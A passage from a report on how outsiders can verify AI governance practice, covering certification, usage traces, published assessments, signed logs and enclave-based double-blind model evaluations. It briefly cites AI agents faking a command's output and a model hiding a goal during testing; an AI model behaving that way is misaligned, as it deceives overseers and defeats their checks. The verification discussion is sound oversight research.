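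Studies disagree on whether ISO 14001 certification improves environmental performance. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) lists two studies in which certified facilities improved their performance and two that reached the opposite conclusion. Studies comparing certified management systems with uncertified ones were just as divided. One team concluded that the certificate added little to an in-house system beyond outside recognition and credibility.

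Yin and Schmeidler suspected that the certificate meant different things at different facilities, so they surveyed all the holders in the United States. Facilities varied widely in how far they had built the standard into their daily work, and some appeared to do little more than the paperwork. Those that had integrated it more fully were more likely to report an environmental improvement and to attribute part of it to the certificate, as were those that had added measurable goals.

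The facilities reported what they had done and how well it had worked, and an enthusiastic manager might exaggerate both. But later facility-level research, published in 2011, points the same way. Certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in environmental performance overall, but certified facilities outperformed uncertified ones when they implemented the standard well.

Some of this variation is deliberate. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that they chose how far to comply with the standard. Their choice depended on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and whether they expected customers to punish a failure to comply. A firm whose customers only asked to see the certificate had less reason to follow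 the standard in practice.

Buyers should expect similar variation among developers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Engineers at one developer may use the risk assessments, while at another a compliance officer may write them in the week before the auditor's visit.

### The accusations against Delve

A more serious possibility is that nobody did the work. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for ISO/IEC 27001 security certificates and SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls.

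In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve of faking much of this. The accusations first appeared in *Delve*, a post on the newsletter site Substack that linked to a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. According to The American Bazaar, the writer claimed to have worked for a former client of Delve. Inc. summarises the main allegations as identical audit reports, invented evidence of security controls, and the use of unaccredited overseas firms as certifiers.

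Delve denied the claims, calling the post misleading and inaccurate, and said the reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes a later statement in which the company blamed "a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower". Delve also said it was removing some audit firms from its network.

These outlets report the accusations without confirming them, and *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, treats them as unproven. Several clients have announced that they are moving to competitors, but they could have done so to protect their reputations, whether or not the accusations are true. None of the allegations concerns ISO/IEC 42001.

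Delve's point about templates is reasonable for descriptions of controls. Honest auditors also reuse standard wording, so identical descriptions are weak evidence of fraud. Identical test results would be much stronger evidence, since two companies are unlikely to have the same number of staff accounts and the same exceptions. An investigator would need the auditors' working papers to see whether anyone ran the tests.

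The allegation about unaccredited certifiers is easier to check. A customer can look for the accreditation mark on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and search the accreditation body's directory. This is worth the few minutes it takes because IANS warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones that face the legal consequences.

### The case for certification

Certification still has advantages over most of the evidence in the earlier sections. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 all work from one set of requirements, so a buyer can roughly compare two suppliers whose certificates have similar scopes. That is harder when auditors each choose their own questions. A supplier can also show one certificate to fifty customers instead of answering fifty questionnaires. This matters most to small firms, and Wasi and colleagues hope that common standards would spare them from repeating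 assessments in every country. They also warn that large companies can capture a standard and make compliance too expensive for everyone else.

Repeat audits are useful because companies change. A certified company knows the auditor will return within a year and ask what it did about last year's problems. The IT staff who hurriedly wrote a procedure for the first audit will have to show records of using it at the second.

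A certifier can also revoke a certificate, whereas a flattering audit report stays in circulation, but the certifier loses a fee when it does so. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. He also found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and judged that none required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe pointed to its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which the state of New York later sued. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in 2004, after users complained, and that the state's case revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million people.

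Certificates would be easier to judge if certifiers published how many applicants they refused and how many certificates they suspended or withdrew. Edelman proposes that regulators require certifiers to publish complaints, and that certifiers be liable for their worst mistakes, which would give them a reason to refuse unqualified applicants.

The standard itself could also require results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme required members to have a management system, as ISO 14001 does, but also to report their environmental performance to the agency and the public every year. A member that made no progress could be removed. Yin and Schmeidler say the programme is widely seen as successful, although their source for the improvements is the agency that ran it. An equivalent for AI would require Hallam to publish its impact ratios every year to keep its certificate.

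## Usage records and measurement from outside

A certification auditor sees a company for a few days a year, but computers usually keep a record whenever an engineer installs a fairness toolkit, runs it or files its results. These records don't depend on anyone remembering the event or choosing to mention it in a survey. But each one captures a single event, such as a click or a file transfer, and readers have to work out what it shows about the tool's use.

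These are the main traces, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Trace | Who holds it | What creates it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star on a code repository | GitHub, which publishes it | A user clicks a button | A click requires no use, and merchants sell them |
| Download | The package registry | A computer requests the file | Most of the computers may be running automatic jobs |
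| Dependent package | The registry, which publishes it | A developer lists the tool as a requirement | Private code doesn't appear |
| Account activity | The tool's vendor | Someone logs in | Logging in isn't assessing anything |
| Run log | The organisation using the tool | The tool processes a model or dataset | Staff may ignore the result |
| Completed document | The organisation, or a public portal | Someone finishes a form | The answers may be copied, late or wrong |
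| Changed decision | The organisation | Someone acts on a result | Something else may have caused the change |

Outsiders can easily get the weak traces, while most of the strong ones stay in private files.

### Stars for sale

GitHub users can star a repository (a project's store of code) to bookmark it or show that they like it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. The paper itself is about stars that people buy from merchants, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

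They built a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- Low activity. An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and leaves no other trace.
- Lockstep. A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least half the group within 30 days.

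A merchant who has promised quick delivery from a limited stock of accounts will find it hard to avoid both.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes. Some genuine users match its patterns by chance, and fake accounts also star famous projects as camouflage, so a project with some fake stars may not have bought any. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up over 10% of all stars. Each repository also needed at least one month with more than 50 suspected fakes that made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars.

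Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to check these figures against. StarScout caught 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other researchers had already identified. To see whether it also flagged honest projects, He and colleagues checked how many of the flagged repositories were gone from GitHub. They found that 90% were, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good indirect evidence, but some of the 18,617 flagged repositories are probably innocent. One of the researchers works for Socket, a security company that now uses the detector to warn its customers.

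About 1% of all GitHub stars belonged to fake-star campaigns, but in July 2024 one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars appeared to have run one. Most of the flagged repositories seem to have spread malware. Among those still online, AI projects were the largest category after spam and phishing, and many were code for academic papers or start-up products. Governance toolkits also often come from academics and start-ups, but the study has no separate count of them.

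Bought stars could also help a governance tool get into the OECD's catalogue, which adds popular GitHub projects automatically.

Buying stars doesn't seem to win lasting attention. In the study's statistical model, 1% more fake stars in one month was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months, the association turned negative, possibly because developers who buy stars also neglect their projects.

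### What 100,000 downloads might mean

A package registry is a server from which programmers fetch code libraries. It counts every request for a file, whether a person or a program made it. Suppose that the registry reports 100,000 downloads of a fairness library in a month. A reader who wants to know how many people installed it might reason like this, with assumptions that are only illustrative:

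| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the reported figure | None | 100,000 downloads |
| Remove mirrors, servers that copy the whole registry | They make 10% of the downloads | 90,000 downloads |
| Remove automated builds, in which a program reassembles and tests software | They make 80% of the rest | 18,000 downloads |
| Combine repeat installs | Each remaining machine installs the library six times a month | 3,000 machines |

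The number of users' machines behind 100,000 downloads depends heavily on the assumptions. If mirrors made 5% of the downloads, builds made 60% of the rest, and each user's machine installed the library twice, there would be 19,000 such machines. If mirrors made 20%, builds made 95% of the rest, and each machine installed it ten times, there would be only 400. These estimates differ by a factor of almost 50, and neither shows whether the users ever ran the library.

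Removing automated builds may also exclude the best users from the count. A company that tests its model for bias every time an engineer changes the code uses the tool as its makers hoped. If it runs 50 builds a day, it makes 1,500 downloads in a 30-day month. At that rate, 48 such companies could account for all 72,000 automated downloads in the example. But a build may also install a library that the program hasn't used for years.

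Download counts can also understate use. If a large bank downloads the library once and 400 engineers install it from an internal server, the registry counts one download.

Counts of dependent packages avoid some of these problems, because a developer has to decide to build on the library. Star counts may mean little by comparison. He et al. found 738 published packages from repositories with suspected fake star campaigns. Their median star count was 380, but 70% had no dependent packages. However, Hallam's tenant-scoring software is private, so it wouldn't appear among the dependents of any fairness library it used. A low count of dependents is therefore weak evidence that companies don't use a tool.

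### From logins to run logs

A vendor that hosts a governance tool on its own servers can see who logs in. It might announce 5,000 active users, meaning accounts that logged in at least once that month. That count could include a compliance officer who logged in only to get an invoice. The vendor also chooses how to define an active user and whether to publish the figure, so the figure is a self-report, though it is based on a usage record.

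Activity can be fake too. About 15% of the accounts in suspected fake-star campaigns on GitHub also added code and created repositories, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a real person ran those accounts.

A run log gives much more detail. Suppose Hallam's fairness toolkit logs the date, model version, dataset and resulting impact ratio each time it runs. Last year's log has 212 lines, but 180 of them came from a nightly job left running on a retired model. The other 32 cover nine of the 14 models that Hallam released, and only six of those nine had a run before launch. The log therefore shows that Hallam tested 43% of its released models before launch.

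One of the six models has 11 runs. The ratio was about 0.74 in the first ten and 0.81 in the last. The engineers may have fixed the model, or they may have tried different test data until the ratio rose above 0.80. The log can show which happened if it identifies both the model version and the dataset. A new model version before the last run suggests a fix, while the same version with a new dataset suggests that the engineers changed the data to pass.

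The log can't show whether anyone read the results or acted on them.

### Canada's published assessments

Outsiders can examine the completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment forms that Canada publishes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete the assessment before putting an automated decision system into service, and to release the results.

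The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for its protective measures may take 15% off its risk score. The final percentage places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

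A single point can change the level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, or high impact. If the department claims 62 points for its protective measures, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, but with 61 points the system stays at Level III. The department answers the questions itself and has to produce evidence only on request, so it has some reason to score itself generously. Under the instructions, it should also choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer, so on risk questions an unknown risk is scored as low.

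A published form has a date, so a reader can check whether the department published it before the system went live. On the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, for example, an assessment of tools for processing privately sponsored refugee applications has a release date of 16 December 2022. The date of the last change is harder to interpret. That record changed on 22 November 2024, and the record for an unrelated staffing pilot changed the day before. This might mean that both departments reviewed their assessments, or that someone tidied up the portal's records.

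Canadian federal departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a series of case studies for the World Privacy Forum. The 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, from November 2025, seem to offer a total to compare this with. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them.

Dividing the 22 assessments by the 409 registered systems gives a rate of 5%. But only 39% of the registered systems were in production, and only 14% served anyone other than government staff. If these shares were independent, about 22 systems would meet both conditions, and the rate would be 100%. Neither figure is right. A program that helps an immigration officer sort applications serves staff, but it may still need an assessment because it affects decisions about applicants. The two counts are also 15 months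 apart, and only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting American risk guidance to Canada, so a missing assessment before then didn't necessarily break the rules.

Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the forms had improved over five years but still varied in quality. He thought they were better when departments consulted his team, which they didn't have to do. He was judging his own programme, so his view is informed but not independent.

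William Tao, an immigration lawyer, learned from papers published with one assessment that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a system sorted applicants for a youth work programme. He and other lawyers had previously asked for such papers with little success. This is evidence that the assessments can inform people outside government, but not that any department changed a system because of one.

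### A decision that changed in Chile

Some evidence from Chile suggests that a governance tool changed a decision. From December 2022, public bodies buying AI had to use a standard bidding template that required suppliers to analyse risks and check for bias. For a second *AI Governance on the Ground* case study (2024), Kaye interviewed Moya, who manages technology projects at SUSESO, Chile's social security and medical insurance agency. The agency used the template to hire suppliers for a model to speed up medical leave claims and for an audit of an existing model for mental health claims.

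Moya said the requirement pushed him to spend time and money on ethical questions despite his deadlines. It also helped him convince colleagues in finance that these questions mattered, and it forced suppliers to document their work. He also complained that the template gave more weight to price than to a supplier's experience with bias or data protection, and that it offered no guidance on how staff and models should share decisions.

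This is a self-report, but it is specific, and parts of it can be checked because Chile posts bidding documents online. The template's own contribution is harder to judge because GobLab, a university laboratory, also advised SUSESO and joined the project's weekly meetings. GobLab might have raised the same questions without a template.

Chile's purchasing agency revoked the template after about a year, while it adjusted to a new procurement law, and offered voluntary guidance instead. A researcher could compare tenders before and after the change to see whether suppliers stopped checking for bias. But according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), the agency continued to work with GobLab, most recently on SUSESO's tenders. If suppliers kept checking, GobLab's advice could be the reason.

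A tool can also change decisions in ways its makers didn't intend. Moya worried that people would use a good fairness score to argue for letting a model decide claims with no human involved. A record that a score influenced a decision wouldn't show whether the influence helped the claimants.

In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore work in practice. She concludes that governments should assess tools before releasing them, but that some flaws may appear only when people use a tool on real systems. Moya's complaint about price concerns a flaw of this kind. Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with checks of a company's procedures. It is voluntary, according to IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024), so the companies that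 publish their results may not be typical.

### Counting model cards

Researchers can sometimes measure adoption without asking anyone. Hugging Face lets developers attach a model card to each model they upload, and anyone can download and read the cards.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that Hugging Face had 55,280 models on 4 July 2022, of which 21,902 (40%) had a non-empty model card. The share for datasets was 28%. The team read a random sample of 378 model cards and found that few gave details of metrics, caveats or recommendations.

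A larger study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) by Liang and colleagues at Stanford University and Hugging Face, analysed 32,111 model cards. It found that most models with substantial downloads had a card, but that the cards varied widely in how much information they contained. The two studies are consistent if many of the models without a card are rarely downloaded. A count of models gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with a million users, so the share of downloads that come with a card may better indicate how often users can find one.

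However, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared more and less popular models on Hugging Face and found no significant difference in how fully their model cards covered the recommended topics. The information in the cards was often vague.

The more recent *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how complete 100 model cards from Hugging Face were, but not how many models have a card. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, and about 60% named unsuitable uses. Only about 20% addressed interpretability, meaning how people can understand why the model gives a particular output. The team seems to have chosen cards for variety and not at random, so the contrast with 2022, when metrics were sparse, doesn't prove that developers have improved.

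Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that cards may attract users, though the download figures would include the automated downloads described above. The result can't show whether writing a card makes a developer more careful, because the researchers wrote the cards.

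A language model can now write a model card in place of the developer, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This may give users useful information about models that had no card before, but it also makes a complete card weaker evidence that the developer thought about the limits of the developer's model.

### Posting AI images to see who labels them

Content Credentials are signed data attached to an image or video that record how someone made it, including whether they used AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for them. Several social media companies have promised to label AI-made content, and a tester can check whether they do by posting some.

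Indicator, a news site, published 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and reported the results in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling would improve.

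Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test of more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test, although the rates also depend on which AI tools the tester used and which device uploaded the files.

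Not all of these files carried Content Credentials, so a missing label wasn't always the platform's fault. Meta's AI tool didn't seem to attach them. It uses a label from an older standard for photo data, run by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Instagram seems to read only the IPTC label and LinkedIn only Content Credentials, while Pinterest reads both. An image from Meta's tool could therefore go unlabelled on LinkedIn even though both companies had followed a standard.

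*The Washington Post* ran a smaller test that avoids this problem, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The newspaper made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube displayed any sign that the video was AI-made. One video isn't enough to reliably estimate how often any platform labels AI-made videos, but the test shows that credentials on a file don't guarantee a label.

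These tests are valuable because the tester knows the right answer, as in the experiments with planted flaws. They also help readers interpret the industry's own figures. Platforms have applied billions of AI labels, according to Indicator, but that total doesn't measure what share of the posts that should have had a label got one. A full test would also include ordinary photographs, to count false alarms.

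### What an outsider can't see

A tool may be used without leaving any public sign. Andy Parsons, who works on Content Credentials at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A tester who sees no label can't tell whether a platform is using the data internally or ignoring it. Searches of employers' websites for New York's bias audits had a similar limitation.

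When a department uses a governance tool only as a formality, that use looks better from outside than it is. For example, the department can publish an assessment in which every answer came from the supplier's brochure. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), a paper on how governments buy AI, warns that procedures meant to protect marginalised groups may turn out to be "performative and ineffective". Reading the published documents helps only up to a point. Das and colleagues found that entries in Canada's register rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or spot its errors, so even a careful reader can't tell whether the human checks work.

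Outsiders usually can't see how the tools affect decisions, either. A developer who notices a serious weakness while writing a model card may retrain the model, and the published card will describe only the improved version. A hospital may read another model's card and decide not to use that model, and the only effect on Hugging Face's records, if any, will be one fewer download.

### Sharing logs without publishing them

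Run logs and approval records would fill many of these gaps, but companies have good reasons to keep them private. A log may reveal an unannounced model, applicants' personal data, or the attacks that got past a safety filter. A record of a low impact ratio could also help someone sue the company.

Hallam could publish totals instead. It might report that it released 14 models last year, tested nine, tested six of those before launch, found ratios below 0.80 in two, and postponed one launch as a result. A landlord would learn far more from these totals than from "we test for bias", and they would reveal nothing about any tenant. The totals should cover a long enough period, because if Hallam released only one model in March, a report of one failure that month would identify it. He et al. similarly published statistics from their fake star data but generally didn't name repositories that they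 might have accused wrongly.

Totals that Hallam calculates itself are still a self-report. To let others check them, Hallam could place the full logs in escrow, where a third party stores them under a contract that specifies who may see them and when. A regulator might get access after a complaint. An auditor might pick some releases from Hallam's public version history, look up their runs in the logs and confirm the totals without publishing anything else.

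This arrangement has drawbacks, and Hallam would probably agree to it only if a law or an important customer required it. Who paid the escrow company would also matter. Hallam's software should deposit each log entry as soon as the toolkit runs, because a company that hands over its logs once a year has twelve months to alter them. The escrow company can protect a log after it arrives, but it needs other evidence to know that nobody changed it before then.

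## Signed logs and attested test runs

Hallam can also keep its logs itself, instead of handing them to an escrow company, and give outsiders a short cryptographic code that would let them detect any later change.

### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. One common type is always 64 characters long, whether the file holds one sentence or an entire language model.

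In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from Hallam's fairness toolkit, with invented four-character hashes to keep the table readable:

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, model 7, ratio 0.74 | None | 9c41 |
| 2 | 5 March, model 7, ratio 0.75 | 9c41 | e7b0 |
| 3 | 9 March, model 8, ratio 0.81 | e7b0 | 52fd |

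If Hallam later changes the ratio in entry 2 from 0.75 to 0.83, the hash of entry 2 becomes 1a86, but entry 3 still contains e7b0. Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 will see that it doesn't match the one in entry 3.

Hallam can fix the mismatch by writing 1a86 into entry 3. This changes the hash of entry 3 from 52fd to, say, c3d8. The whole chain is consistent again, and a reader who sees only the new version can't tell that anything was changed.

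Somebody outside Hallam therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. If Hallam emailed 52fd to a landlord on 9 March, she can ask for the log in December and check that the third entry still has that hash. She doesn't need to see the log before then. If Hallam sends a hash only once a week, it has up to a week to rewrite the newest entries.

Hallam might deny having sent the hash, so the landlord should ask for a digital signature. Hallam signs with a private key, a secret number that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this hash. The signature doesn't replace the outside copy, because Hallam could also sign the rewritten chain.

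A signed manifest applies the same tools to a set of files. It might list the hashes of a model, its test code and its test results, with one signature over the whole list. An auditor who receives the files can check that they match the hashes Hallam signed.

Wasi and colleagues hope that their proposed labels for AI systems will spread as the software bill of materials did. They write that this machine-readable list of a program's components became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, without any treaty.

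### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Hashes are less useful when the company won't hand over the files. Brackley, the fictional developer of language models, wants to keep its model's weights secret, and its auditor wants to keep her test questions secret because Brackley could train its next model on them. Brackley can read any questions she sends through its ordinary service.

Both can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to run audits inside one in *Attestable Audits*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the underlying checks in more detail in *Double Blind Evals*. Put together, an attested evaluation works roughly like this:

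1. Brackley and the auditor agree on the program that will run the evaluation, and publish its source code.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes, using a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burnt into the chip.
3. Both parties check the report. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. A random number that the auditor has just supplied shows that the report is new. The hashes should match those of the agreed program.
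4. Brackley sends its model and the auditor sends her test code and questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program hashes the model and the tests, runs the tests, and releases only the overall result.
6. The processor signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes, and the program publishes the statement in a public log.

A customer can check the signature and learn what score a model got on a set of tests, with both the model and the tests identified by their hashes. She sees neither the model nor the questions, so she has to trust someone else's judgement that the questions were good. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the tests.

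Step 3 works only if anyone can build the program from its source code and get an identical file. Otherwise the auditor knows the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. If the file is reproducible, a single honest outsider can expose a substitution by building it and getting a different hash.

### The Cambridge prototype

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so the team used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and stored its weights less precisely to compress it. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

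| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper lists the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but its prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU.

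The GPU ran the uncompressed model, which helps explain its higher accuracy. An audit of a compressed model can therefore produce different results from an audit of the original. The design includes a signed statement that one model is a compressed version of the other, but the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike.

Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by giving them false information about where data sits in memory. Repeating an audit on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model, because they would need to break only one enclave.

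### Costs have fallen

Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs might cut the overhead to about five times. Newer measurements are much lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with its confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode slowed the models by about 1–3% with good settings, but the slowdown could reach 30–40% with standard software settings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for one with 70 billion.

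Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was. In March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* called running large models entirely inside enclaves impractical. In May, Seth and Sankarapu wrote that checks inside enclaves were feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but "aspirational" at 405 billion and above. In June, Asad and Grunseid published tests that included a model with 397 billion parameters on eight GPUs.

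This weakens the objection about cost but doesn't settle it. That model uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, and Seth and Sankarapu had in mind experiments on a model's internal activity, which are more demanding than generating replies. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its cost.

### A test of a commercial model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluation ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model Google sells, in an enclave with one GPU on Google's cloud. An earlier trial with Anthropic had used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five test questions.

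AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but don't give the model's scores.

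The pilot shows that a large company will put a commercial model into such a system. It is weaker evidence that the auditors no longer had to trust the company, because some of Google's code went unchecked. The full design lets each party hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Google's code to allow this check was too much work, and AVERI knowingly accepted the gap.

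The auditors also relied on Google in other ways. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. Many of the paper's authors work for Google, and most of the others work for organisations that took part.

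Trask and colleagues say computing costs are no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more of the effort, and will probably get cheaper only if companies and auditors reuse the same contracts and software.

### Proof without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a hardware maker. Brackley would publish a hash-like commitment to its model, then attach a mathematical proof to each result showing that this model produced it. Anyone could check the proof without learning the weights.

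Producing the proof is slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs. If it were a thousand times slower, a one-hour test would take about six weeks. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs on small models, but of the two methods, only enclaves are close to practical for the largest models.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the record may have been false from the start. In one of New York's bias audits, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. A hash chain would have preserved those scores. It would also have preserved the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents faked the output of a command, if the system had hashed them after the agents wrote them.

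Attestation improves on a signed log by showing that a particular program produced the result. But it can't show that the program measured the right thing. If Hallam feeds its toolkit a dataset in which every applicant is alike, the enclave will correctly attest to a ratio of 1.

A company can also leave runs out of the log. Trask and colleagues cite research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, in which one developer had privately tested 27 variants and published the top scorer. If the 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 4 points too high on average. If Brackley attested only that top-scoring run, the score would still be too high even though the attestation was genuine.

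Numbering the entries exposes a deleted run, but not one that was never logged. Secret test questions give better protection. If the questions are readable only inside the enclave, and the program needs the auditor's approval before each run, she can count the attempts. Brackley could still practise on similar questions of its own.

Even complete and honest test results may be for the wrong model because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out, testing a model's behaviour can't establish that customers get the expected version. Schnabl and colleagues propose to serve customers from an enclave as well. It would load only a model whose hash matched the audited one, and it would sign each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. A customer could later show a regulator that an audited model had given her a dangerous answer.

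This would only partly address configuration drift. The hash of the weights stays the same if Brackley loosens a filter or adds a search tool, so the signed statement has to cover filters and tools too. Any retraining changes the hash, so Brackley would need a new audit for each retrained release.

Attestation also can't give a behavioural test more power than it already has. Seth and Sankarapu's argument that a model may hide a goal throughout testing applies equally to tests in an enclave. They therefore want to use enclaves to examine the model's internal activity without exposing its weights. In their proposed pilot, a developer would claim, for instance, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

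- A statistical test that predicts from the model's activity whether a prompt calls for a refusal.
- An experiment that identifies which components the refusals depend on.
- A comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

A verifier would try to reproduce each one in an enclave, with pass marks set in advance and a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single GPU. It would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. This would partly address the problem of missing runs, but the pilot is still a proposal.

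### What companies offer now

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented about their AI services in May 2026. The study rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling deployed models, including these five:

| Method | What the four companies offered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but no company offered this through its model service | Near-term (about 2–3 years) |
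| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nothing | Needs research (about 5–10 years) |
| A signed certificate for each output | Nothing | Needs research |
| Signatures on a model's reasoning or requests to use tools | Anthropic and Google | Deployable |
| Evaluation reports | Amazon, Google and OpenAI had services that produce them, but none signed the results | Deployable as ordinary reports; signed results need research |

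"Deployable" here means that a major company already sells the underlying technology. For example, Anthropic's systems use the signatures on reasoning to confirm that a passage a customer sends back came from Claude, but outsiders can't use them to check this. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods. They agreed on five. One of the two disagreements was about these signatures, which the second rater considered less ready.

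The ratings also depend on who might try to defeat the method. Ansari judged enclave attestation only partly effective against a government that runs its own models, because the government might compromise the signing keys or the attestation service. Ansari rated none of the 20 methods fully adequate in that case. This limitation matters for the highest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which relies on tamper-evident records to catch deliberate deception.

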